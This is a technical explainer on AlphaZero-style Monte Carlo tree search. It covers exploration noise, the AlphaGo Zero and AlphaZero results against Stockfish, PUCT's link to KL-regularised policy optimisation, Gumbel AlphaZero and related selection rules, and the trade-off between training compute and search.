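Without noise, the root would need about 17,800 visits before the search tried the move, so a search of 1,600 simulations would never try it. With noise, about one search in 20 tries it. If untried moves count as losses and the gap is 1 instead of 0.2, about one search in 85 does. These chances are small, but AlphaGo Zero runs hundreds of millions of searches, and what it learns from one position carries over to similar ones.

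After the first try, the action value mainly determines how many more visits a move gets. A good move can gather visits, and training then raises its prior, so later searches no longer depend on luck to find it. A move whose value is 0.4 below the best move's gets only three or four visits out of 1,600, even with the highest prior in the table. Those visits still enter the training target. Wu points out that most of the moves the noise favours are bad, so AlphaZero trains its network to predict some visits that only the noise caused. KataGo, which also forces a minimum number of visits to such moves, subtracts the surplus before training.

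### Starting games from other positions

Trudeau and Bowling argue in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) that this randomness mostly explores the early part of the game. Sampling moves for longer would reach more late positions, but it would also train the value output on the results of weaker play. Their program, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from positions stored from earlier games or searches. These games are also shorter, so the same amount of play produces more results to learn from. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of training.

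Go-Exploit picks its stored positions at random. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, prefer those where the program's evaluations differed most from the eventual result. They call this difference regret, but it isn't the regret of bandit theory. Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, their method averaged 77 Elo above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. By those figures, Go-Exploit was 12 points weaker than AlphaZero, so varied starting positions may not help much unless the program chooses them well. When Tsai and colleagues continued training an already strong 9×9 Go network, their method raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit brought no improvement.

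### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. They measured the network's size in residual blocks, which are pairs of layers whose output is added to their input.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
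| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and played the 100-game match against it after 72 hours. Each side had two hours of thinking time. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Part of the gain came from the network's design. When Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games, residual blocks added more than 600 Elo over the older layers used in AlphaGo Lee. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, although the merged network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves.

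AlphaGo Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same network design and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games, took handcrafted features as input and used rollouts. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858. That difference implies an expected win rate of 87%, close to the 89 wins in the match. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The match result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of training without human games, because Master's inputs and use of rollouts also differed.

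In a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues used the 20-block design for both networks. The one trained on human games from the KGS server predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. The self-play network from the short run predicted only 49.0%, and the one from the long run 51.3%. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of the start of training. Prediction accuracy counts any move that differs from the professional's as an error, even if it is better. The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, so its advantage in play may come as much from its values as from its priors.

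Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. AlphaZero has the same loss as AlphaGo Zero, but z can also be 0, for a draw. It runs 800 simulations per move in training instead of 1,600. It doesn't use rotated and reflected copies of positions, because the rules of chess and shogi aren't symmetrical. The search settings are the same for every game, apart from the noise.

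AlphaZero also drops the 400-game check, so the latest network always generates the next games. Researchers haven't settled whether a check is worthwhile. KataGo uses a looser one, in which a new network must win at least 100 of 200 games.

The Dirichlet parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. Multiplying the parameter by the number of moves gives about 10 in both chess and Go, so the noise favours a similar number of moves in each game. KataGo recalculates the parameter for every position. AlphaZero's pseudocode draws the random numbers for a Dirichlet sample but does not divide them by their total, which averages about 10. A program that copied it literally would add about ten times too much noise.

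AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs. Training took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, and 12 hours and 24 million games for shogi. In their first Go match, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero, but only against the version trained for 3 days. The training loop does not inherently require this much computation. KataGo later surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of ELF's computation, although some of KataGo's improvements are specific to Go.

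### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, a champion program that combines alpha-beta search with a handcrafted evaluation. DeepMind reported a second, larger match in *Science* in December 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, changed the conditions considerably:

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
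|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The 2017 match conditions drew immediate criticism. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the result not particularly meaningful. He said that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its developers had worked hard on deciding when to spend longer on a move. He also said that the version was a year old, ran more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too small a hash table, which stores positions already analysed. (Stockfish searched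 about 4.2 billion positions a minute, and the table held one gigabyte, or about a quarter of a byte for each.) The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes Collados, who found the time limit odd because most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game.

The preprint included 1,200 further games from common human openings, of which AlphaZero won 290 and lost 24, but these games didn't address Romstad's complaints about Stockfish's set-up. In the 2018 match, which did address them, Stockfish managed its own time and ran on the number of cores used in a major computer championship. AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018), Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a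 thirtieth.

Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.45%, equivalent to its lead shrinking from about 100 Elo to about 52. The first match therefore probably exaggerated the margin, though DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero between the matches.

The hardware dispute is harder to resolve because there is no neutral machine on which to compare the two programs. AlphaZero depends on chips such as TPUs and graphics cards, which Stockfish can't use. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero had played on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on the equivalent of his laptop. Both claims were wrong. AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs only in training and played on one machine with four. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a summary of the 2018 results, describes one of these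 TPUs as roughly as fast as a commercially available graphics card.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games in 2018 against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, and 46% when it had only a hundredth of Elmo's time. Silver and colleagues suggest that it can play well while searching so few positions because its network concentrates the search on the most promising lines. In the preprint, they also give a possible reason based on the values instead of the priors. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry a single large error up to the root.

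## Why the visit counts are usually better than the prior

AlphaZero's training makes progress only if the search policy is better than the prior that guided the search. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill and colleagues offer an explanation of why it usually is. They show that PUCT's visit counts approximate the policy that maximises average action value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The exact policy is never worse than the prior when both are evaluated with the search's own action values.

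### A penalty for leaving the prior

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For the prior P and another policy y over the same moves, it is

KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / y(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which policy comes first. In the three-move example, moves A, B and C had priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and received 25, 11 and 64 of the first 100 visits. The divergence is 0.80 with the prior first and 1.28 with the visit shares first. With the prior first, it is infinite if the other policy gives zero probability to a move whose prior is positive.

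The optimisation problem is to find the policy y that maximises

F(y) = Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y)

The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn from y, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this regularised policy optimisation, and several training methods use it to stop a policy from changing too much in one update. For a position with K legal moves and N visits, the weight that corresponds to PUCT is

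λ = c √N / (K + N)

In the example, c is 1.5 and the action values are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, so λ is 0.146 after 100 visits. The table compares three policies at that weight.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected value | KL divergence | Penalty | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (the prior) | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.365 | 2.11 | 0.307 | 0.058 |
| 0.248, 0.117, 0.635 | 0.266 | 0.79 | 0.115 | 0.151 |

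Playing C nine times out of ten has the highest expected value but incurs a large penalty. The last row gives the best possible compromise between value and penalty, and it is very close to the visit shares.

### How PUCT approaches the solution

To see why, let h(a) be a move's share of the visits after adding one imaginary visit to every move:

h(a) = ( 1 + N(a) ) / ( K + N )

The imaginary visit matches the 1 in PUCT's divisor. Substituting h into the formula turns the bonus into λ P(a) / h(a), so PUCT selects the move with the largest

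Q(a) + λ P(a) / h(a)

This expression is also the slope of F at the current visit shares, the rate at which F rises as the policy gives move a slightly more probability. PUCT therefore visits the move for which an increase in share would raise F fastest. The visit also reduces the other moves' shares, but Grill and colleagues show that this effect is the same whichever move is visited, so it doesn't alter the choice.

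At the maximum of F, moving probability from one move to another can't improve the result, so the slopes must all be equal. If α is their common value, then Q(a) + λ P(a) / y(a) = α for every move, which gives

y(a) = λ P(a) / ( α − Q(a) )

Only α is still unknown, and it must make the probabilities sum to 1. Their sum falls as α rises, so exactly one value of α above the highest Q works. It lies between the largest value of Q(a) + λ P(a) and the largest Q(a) plus λ, and a program can find it by repeatedly halving that interval. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) instead uses Newton's method, which starts at the lower end and uses the slope of the sum to choose each step.

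In the example, α lies between 0.407, where the probabilities sum to 1.37, and 0.546, where they sum to 0.32. Newton's method reaches 0.41146 in three steps, and the solution is then

- A: 0.1456 × 0.70 / 0.41146 = 0.248
- B: 0.1456 × 0.25 / 0.31146 = 0.117
- C: 0.1456 × 0.05 / 0.01146 = 0.635

These probabilities correspond to 24.8, 11.7 and 63.5 visits out of 100, and the actual counts are all within one visit of these values. The PUCT scores at that point are 0.404 for A, 0.4125 for B and 0.4115 for C, all within 0.01 of α. The next visit goes to B, whose share h is slightly below its share in the exact solution.

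PUCT never selects a move whose share h already exceeds its share in the exact solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no share could end up more than (K − 1) / (K + N) away from it. This bound is 2 percentage points in the example but 31 points for a Go position with 362 moves and 800 visits, so the guarantee is weak in short searches. In a real search, the solution also shifts whenever the action values change.

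### The prior's fading influence

The weight λ rises until the number of visits equals the number of moves and then falls, eventually halving each time the visits quadruple. In the example it is 0.146 at 100 visits, 0.015 at 10,000 and 0.0015 at a million. This explains why C ended up with more than 99% of a million visits, even though its prior was only 0.05.

The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly bad moves lose their share of visits. If the penalty were KL(y, P) instead, the solution would be proportional to P(a) e^(Q(a)/λ), and after 10,000 visits A's probability would be less than one in ten billion, compared with 2.6% under PUCT.

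### Why the solution improves on the prior

The prior is one of the policies scored by F, and its penalty is zero, so its score equals its expected value. The best policy must score at least as high. Since the best policy's penalty can't be negative, its expected value must also be at least as high as the prior's. In the example, the expected value rises from 0.045 under the prior to 0.266 under the best policy.

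The argument depends on accurate action values. If they are wrong, the search can shift visits away from a good move that the prior had rated correctly. The visit counts also have to be close to the exact solution, which may not happen in a short search.

The three-move example shows how much the visit shares and the exact solution can differ. After 21 simulations, C still has no visits, but the exact solution gives the three moves 63%, 33% and 4%, so training on it would leave C's prior almost unchanged. Simulation 22 then gives C a value of 0.4. This raises C's share of the visits to only one in 22, but raises its share in the exact solution to 35%.

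But if the single evaluation of C were badly wrong, the exact solution would immediately give a third of the probability to a bad move, because for a given total number of visits, the formula treats an average over one visit the same as an average over a hundred. Visit counts react more slowly, so a single bad evaluation affects them less.

### Using the exact solution instead of counts

Grill and colleagues tested the exact solution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game's rules. They used it as the training target, the policy for choosing actions in the game, and the rule for sampling moves inside the search tree. They kept the settings they had tuned for ordinary MuZero, so any bias from tuning should favour ordinary MuZero.

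On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, both versions did worse with 5 simulations per move than with 50. The exact solution was far ahead of the other version at 5 simulations, comparable to it at about 24, and only slightly ahead at 50. Each result is the average of eight training runs.

With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from changing the training target. With 50, changing the target or the choice of actions made no noticeable difference, and the improvement came from sampling inside the tree, probably because positions deep in the tree have few visits even when the root has many.

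The same pattern appeared in Cheetah Run, in which a program controls a simulated running robot from camera images. The exact solution did better with 4 simulations, and with 50 it learned faster but reached the same final level. After training on four robot tasks, it scored 644 against MuZero's 533 on one task, and the two methods scored within 16 points of each other on each of the other three.

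Frankston and Howard go further and replace the adaptive search with the exact solution. Their program, RMCTS, first divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior, both at the root and at every position below it. It then works back from the leaves, using the exact solution at each position to average the values of the moves. In the three-move example, C would get about 5 of 100 simulations, but the exact solution would give it more than 60% of the final probability.

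RMCTS can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch because its visits don't depend on earlier results. A search of 1,024 simulations from a single Othello position took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for PUCT. The PUCT program evaluated one position at a time in that test, so the gap would be smaller against a program that uses virtual loss to form batches. When both programs searched many positions together, as they do in training, RMCTS was about three times as fast.

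The drawback is that RMCTS can't send extra simulations to a move that turns out well. Even so, Frankston and Howard found that in Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, networks trained with RMCTS matched those trained with PUCT in about a third of the training time.

### When a search makes the policy worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which searching lowers the expected value. A position has three moves with values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who draws a move from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A program that spends its only two simulations on the two most probable moves and then plays the better of them scores 0, because both moves are worth 0.

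PUCT makes the same mistake here if untried moves have an assumed value of 0. The first simulation goes to the first move. Dividing that move's prior by two gives 0.25, so the second simulation goes to the second move, whose prior is 0.3. The third simulation returns to the first move, and only the fourth visits the third move. If the search stops after two or three simulations, training on the visit shares teaches the network never to play the only good move. After four simulations, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and choosing moves with these probabilities has an expected value of 0.25, which is better than the prior's.

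The loss is largest when the untried moves have a substantial combined prior. A search of 800 simulations in Go also leaves many moves untried, but their combined prior is usually small, so dropping them does little harm on average. AlphaZero's Dirichlet noise doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Danihelka and colleagues point out that it can make an already optimal network policy worse.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

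Danihelka and colleagues' remedy changes how the program chooses which moves to search at the root. Gumbel AlphaZero draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each legal move a and adds it to ln P(a). Move a has the highest total with probability exactly P(a), so taking the move with the highest total is equivalent to sampling one move from the prior. Taking the moves with the m highest totals is equivalent to sampling m different moves from the prior without replacement.

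The program searches these moves and then chooses the one with the highest

g(a) + ln P(a) + k Q(a)

where k is a positive number and g(a) is the same random number as before. If the action values are correct, this choice is at least as good on average as sampling from the prior. The move that the prior alone would have produced has the highest g(a) + ln P(a), so it is always among those searched. Another move can overtake it only by having a higher action value. Each draw therefore either keeps the original move or replaces it with a better one.

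In the counterexample, a sample of two moves includes the good one 49% of the time. With a large k, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49. It can't fall below 0.2 for any positive k.

Single evaluations are unreliable in a real game, so the program has to visit promising moves more than once. It uses sequential halving, which divides the simulations into equal phases and drops the worse half of the moves after each phase. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, each move gets about 3 visits in the first phase. The surviving 8 get about 6 more each, the next 4 about 12, and the last 2 about 25. This suits the root better than PUCT does because only the final choice matters there. Coulom objected to minimising regret for the same reason in 2006. The weight k is 50 plus the highest visit count at the root, so the prior matters less as the search gets longer.

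Gumbel AlphaZero also replaces the visit counts as the training target. Its target is proportional to P(a) e^(k Q(a)), the same form as the solution with the KL divergence reversed. For a move without visits, the program uses an estimate of the position's value under the prior as Q(a). Danihelka and colleagues call this step completing the action values. Probability then shifts from moves that prove worse than this estimate to moves that prove better.

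Suppose that in the counterexample the search has visited only the first two moves, and the program correctly estimates the position's value as 0.2. With k set to 5 to keep the numbers simple, the target probabilities for the three moves are 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405. The unvisited third move's probability doubles because the other two moves have values below the position's value. In practice the estimate is imperfect, and Danihelka and colleagues got better results from blending the value network's output with the values of visited moves than from using the network's output alone.

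"Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel" tests its method mainly in MuZero. On 9×9 Go, it trains networks with 2 to 200 simulations per move and tests them all with 800. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On Ms Pacman, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and the Gumbel version learned with 2. The Atari tests with up to 18 simulations didn't use sequential halving, so the improvement there is mostly attributable to the sampling method.

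The advantage is much smaller when there are many simulations. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions matched or exceeded MuZero on full-sized Go and AlphaZero on chess. The prior also remains useful after the search. On Beam Rider, an Atari game whose screen doesn't show everything that matters, performance fell when the action values had so much weight that the prior had almost no effect.

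### Sampling many paths at once

Oren and colleagues use the same kind of improved policy in Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search, the randomised alternative to virtual loss that they published in May 2026. At every position, when drawing a path, the program calculates a policy proportional to P(a) e^(k Q(a)), as in Gumbel AlphaZero. It then flattens this policy by raising each probability to the power 1/1.5, so that fewer paths coincide.

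Flattening favours unlikely moves, so the program gives each path a weight that corrects for this. At each move along the path, it multiplies the weight by the move's intended probability divided by its flattened one. If several paths reach the same leaf, the program merges them. It then updates the tree as if the batch had contained

1 / Σ w²

visits, where the w are the merged weights, scaled to sum to 1. If four equally weighted paths reach four different leaves, they count as 4 visits. If three of them reach the same leaf, the merged weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the batch counts as 1.6.

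A final correction reduces the effect of an avoidable blunder on the search's averages. When a new position turns out to be terrible, the program recalculates the policy that led to it and lowers the path's weight before passing the value up the tree. An ordinary search would add the bad value at full weight to every average along the path, even though the player could choose another move.

The tests against virtual loss covered full-sized Go and chess, 9×9 Go, chess on a 5×5 board, Snake, Rubik's Cube, three simulated robots, and a language model solving Sokoban puzzles. In 9×9 Go, the researchers added the corrections one at a time, and each improved the program.

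These comparisons measure how well the methods use parallel hardware and don't show an improvement over PUCT running one simulation at a time. In self-play training, the network learned more from each position with four parallel search paths than with a one-path Gumbel search, but the four paths also required four times as many evaluations. When Oren and colleagues cut the number of training positions to a quarter to compensate, the two methods performed about equally.

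### Taking account of how much results vary

Weichart also uses the optimisation problem to derive new selection rules. He starts with a bonus that contains no prior and finds the penalty whose slope produces it. He then changes the penalty to measure departure from the prior, and takes its slope to get the new bonus. For UCT, this puts the prior inside the square root, which gives the alternative that Grill and colleagues had already described.

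Weichart's new rules come from UCB-V, a bandit algorithm that explores a machine less if its payoffs vary little. Let SD(a) be the standard deviation of the results obtained through move a. The rule closest to PUCT, called PUCT-V, selects the move with the largest

Q(a) + √2 P(a) SD(a) √N / (1 + N(a)) + 3 P(a) ln N / (1 + N(a))

The second rule, UCT-V-P, keeps UCT's slower decay:

Q(a) + √2 SD(a) √( P(a) ln N / (1 + N(a)) ) + 3 P(a) ln N / (1 + N(a))

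The last term in each rule keeps the bonus positive when the first few results happen to agree. For a move with a prior of 0.25 and 100 visits, in a position with 10,000 visits, PUCT-V gives a bonus of 0.10 if the move's results have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.24 if the standard deviation is 0.5. PUCT with a constant of 1.25 gives 0.31 in both cases. The program stores only one extra number per position, and Weichart measured no loss of speed.

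PUCT-V had lower regret than PUCT on two-armed bandits and on artificial trees, where its lead grew as the trees became deeper and wider. Weichart also trained networks with 64 simulations per move on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and tested them without search. PUCT-V did better than PUCT on Asterix and Seaquest, which involve chance, and about as well on the games that don't.

The clearest result comes from Animal Shogi, a miniature version of shogi. The table shows win rates against a fixed opponent after training, with the average and range of three runs.

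| Selection rule | Average win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PUCT | 55% | 54–59% |
| PUCT-V | 75% | 60–86% |
| UCT with a prior | 52% | 48–57% |
| UCT-V-P | 71% | 67–75% |

The worst PUCT-V run did slightly better than the best PUCT run, but three runs are too few to estimate the gain precisely. Weichart also didn't test the rules on full-sized Go or chess.

### Formulas found by a program

In *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the journal version of his work, Cazenave had a program list every expression of up to eight symbols built from the prior, the visit counts, a constant and ordinary arithmetic, which does not require a derivation. Of about 4.5 million expressions, 99,571 contained both multiplication and division, rose with the prior and fell with a move's visits.

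Testing all the expressions in matches would have taken far too long. Cazenave instead stored the results of searches from 1,700 Go positions, so a program could replay a search without running the network. He ranked each expression by how well a short search using it reproduced the choices of a much longer PUCT search. PUCT's own formula came fourth for the root, which suggests the ranking is sensible.

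The best new expression for positions near the leaves was

P(a) / ln( n + e^(e^T) )

where n is the move's visit count plus one and T is the position's count plus one. Cazenave's program used it only while T was at most 4, but such positions account for 49% of all the positions that a 256-simulation search passes through. The double exponential is so large that n hardly matters. The bonus is about 0.36 times the prior when T is 1, 0.14 times when T is 2 and 0.02 times when T is 4. The prior therefore has most influence on the first selection, and the action values soon take over.

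For the root node, one of the best expressions was P(a) T^(1/4) / n, which replaces PUCT's square root with a fourth root. The table shows the win rates of both expressions against PUCT with a tuned constant, from 800 games at each setting. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

| Simulations per move | New term near the leaves | New term at the root |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 52.9% | 53.1% |
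| 256 | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| 512 | 53.1% | 53.4% |
| 1,024 | 54.3% | 47.5% |

The gain near the leaves is small, between 20 and 37 Elo, but it appears at every search length. The root term loses its advantage at 1,024 simulations. Cazenave had selected it using searches of 128 to 512 simulations, so it may suit only short searches. The program also won only 44% of its games when it used the root term throughout the tree, which supports using separate rules for the root and the positions below it. All these games used a network with fewer than 100,000 weights, and different formulas might work better with a stronger network.

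Cazenave also generated terms for sequential halving. With 64 simulations divided among the six moves with the highest priors, a program that kept the moves with the best total evaluations won 41.5% of its games against PUCT. Adding 0.04 ln P(a) to each total raised this to 56.5%, over 400 games. This sum of the log prior and a value term that grows with visits is close to the formula Danihelka and colleagues had derived for Gumbel AlphaZero. *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (Cazenave, 2024), an earlier version of the work, sampled expressions at random and found root terms that were competitive with PUCT at 32 evaluations per move.

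## How strong the network is alone, and what search adds

A policy network can play without search by evaluating the position once and choosing the move with the highest probability. Rating the same network with and without search shows how much search adds during play. It is harder to measure how much of the network's own strength comes from the searches it learned from.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

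Silver and colleagues entered the network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in a tournament both with and without search. Every program had up to five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | one evaluation per move |

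Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's bare network. By the Elo formula, the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, a rate too low to check by playing games. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, five seconds of search would allow roughly 20,000.

The bare network is also strong. It is rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs and had beaten a professional, so it should win more than a third of their games. The 2016 policy network was rated 1,517 without search. Both papers give AlphaGo Fan almost the same rating (3,140 and 3,144), so their scales are roughly comparable, and the bare network gained about 1,500 points from the first paper to the second.

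The tournament measures only what searching during play adds to one finished network. It doesn't measure search's whole contribution, because the network had also learned from the visit counts of searches in 29 million games. A network trained without those counts might have rated far below 3,055. The player without search also uses only the network's move probabilities, not its value output, so some of the 2,130-point difference must come from using the values.

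The ranking of the four AlphaGo versions doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either, because adding residual layers and merging the policy and value networks together gained about 1,200 Elo. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain from merging partly to speed, since one evaluation now supplies both outputs, but mainly to the network having to find features that serve both purposes. The combined gain is slightly larger than the 1,119 Elo gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. This comparison is rough, because gains from separate tests don't simply add up and AlphaGo Lee had twelve times as many chips as AlphaGo Master. Still, much of the progress credited to self-play may have come from a better network design.

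### Strength and the number of simulations

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates a chess network at 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The first 10,000 simulations added 1,456 points, an average of 364 for each factor of ten. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137.

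Part of the slowdown may come from parallel search. The program evaluated one leaf at a time in searches of up to 1,000 simulations, but four at a time at 10,000 simulations and sixteen at 100,000. Simulations that start before earlier results arrive are usually less well directed.

The same work includes a much smaller network trained to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. The small network had a rating of 2,697 with 10,000 simulations and 2,873 with 100,000. Even with ten times as many simulations, it was 241 points weaker than the large network. The comparison somewhat favors the large network, because a small network can run more simulations in the same time.

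### Exchanging training for search

A designer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train the network or to search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between the two in Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and rate every other player against it.

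Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games against each other, with 64 simulations per move. On every board size, the best strength available for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. While strength was rising, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

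Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. Ten times as much training compute let a player keep the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, down to no search. To match its original strength, a player that needed 512 nodes would therefore need about 34 after ten times the training, two or three after a hundred times, and no search after about 200 times.

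This surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. However, training is done once and search is repeated at every move, so extra training becomes the better use of computation for a program that will play enough games.

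At the same rate, replacing AlphaGo Zero's roughly 20,000 simulations would take some 4,500 times its training compute, but we have little reason to trust the rate that far. The best players in Jones's experiments had reached perfect play, where more search can't help, and the networks were tiny. His search also used a version of Grill and colleagues' exact solution instead of plain visit counts, with an exploration constant of about 1/16, which gave the prior much less influence than usual.

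Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar growth with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row marble game on a board with rotating quarters. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such regularities let a designer work out the best network size for a given amount of training compute in advance. When Neumann and Gros extended their curves to DeepMind's programs, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero looked too small for the compute used to train them, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. They caution that Go and chess may follow different curves, and that a smaller network takes less compute to run, which matters when time per move is limited. The best network for playing without search may therefore be much larger than the best one for playing with it.

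### Search only at play time

The 2016 AlphaGo trained on human games and self-play without search, and used search only in matches. Scheiermann and Konen (2022), in *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, tested the same arrangement on an ordinary computer. Their program learned a value function for Othello through self-play without search. The function consists of many lookup tables, each covering a pattern of seven squares. It has no separate policy output, so during play the program converted the values of the available moves into priors with a softmax and ran 10,000 simulations with AlphaGo Zero's selection formula.

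The opponent was Edax, a strong Othello program whose level sets its search depth. The value function alone won fewer than half its games from level 2 up, and so did a plain Monte Carlo search with 10,000 simulations. The two combined beat Edax up to level 7 after less than two hours of training, so nearly all the strength in this case came from combining them.

Search helped in the other games too. In Connect Four, the value function won 91% of its games alone and 99% with 1,000 simulations per move when it moved first against a nearly perfect opponent. It solved 75% of scrambled 2×2×2 Rubik's Cubes alone and all of them with 200 simulations or more. On the 3×3×3 cube, it solved about 25% alone, and search doubled or tripled that share, but many cubes remained unsolved because the values were too inaccurate.

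Scheiermann and Konen also put the search inside Othello training and compared the results in three ways:

- With the same two hours of training, a program that didn't search could play 250,000 training games. One that ran 1,000 simulations per move could play only 1,200, and it couldn't compete with Edax at any level.
- With 12,000 training games each, programs that searched in training took up to 153 times as long as the original two-hour run and were still considerably weaker than its product against levels 5 to 9.
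- With 250,000 training games each, 100 simulations per move in training raised the win rate against level 8 from 34% to 66%, at 30 times the computing cost.

Search made each training game more useful, but when compute was limited, the extra games that could be played without search helped more. The test also leaves out much of what search does in AlphaZero. The program had no policy output to train, so it couldn't learn from the visit counts and benefited only from better games. Scheiermann and Konen acknowledge that Olivaw, an Othello program closer to AlphaZero's design, beat Edax up to level 10. Olivaw's training took about 30 days on GPUs and TPUs.

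### Chess networks that play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a transformer could learn to replace. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves from human games, estimating the chance of winning after each one. This would take a single processor about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million adjustable weights then learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

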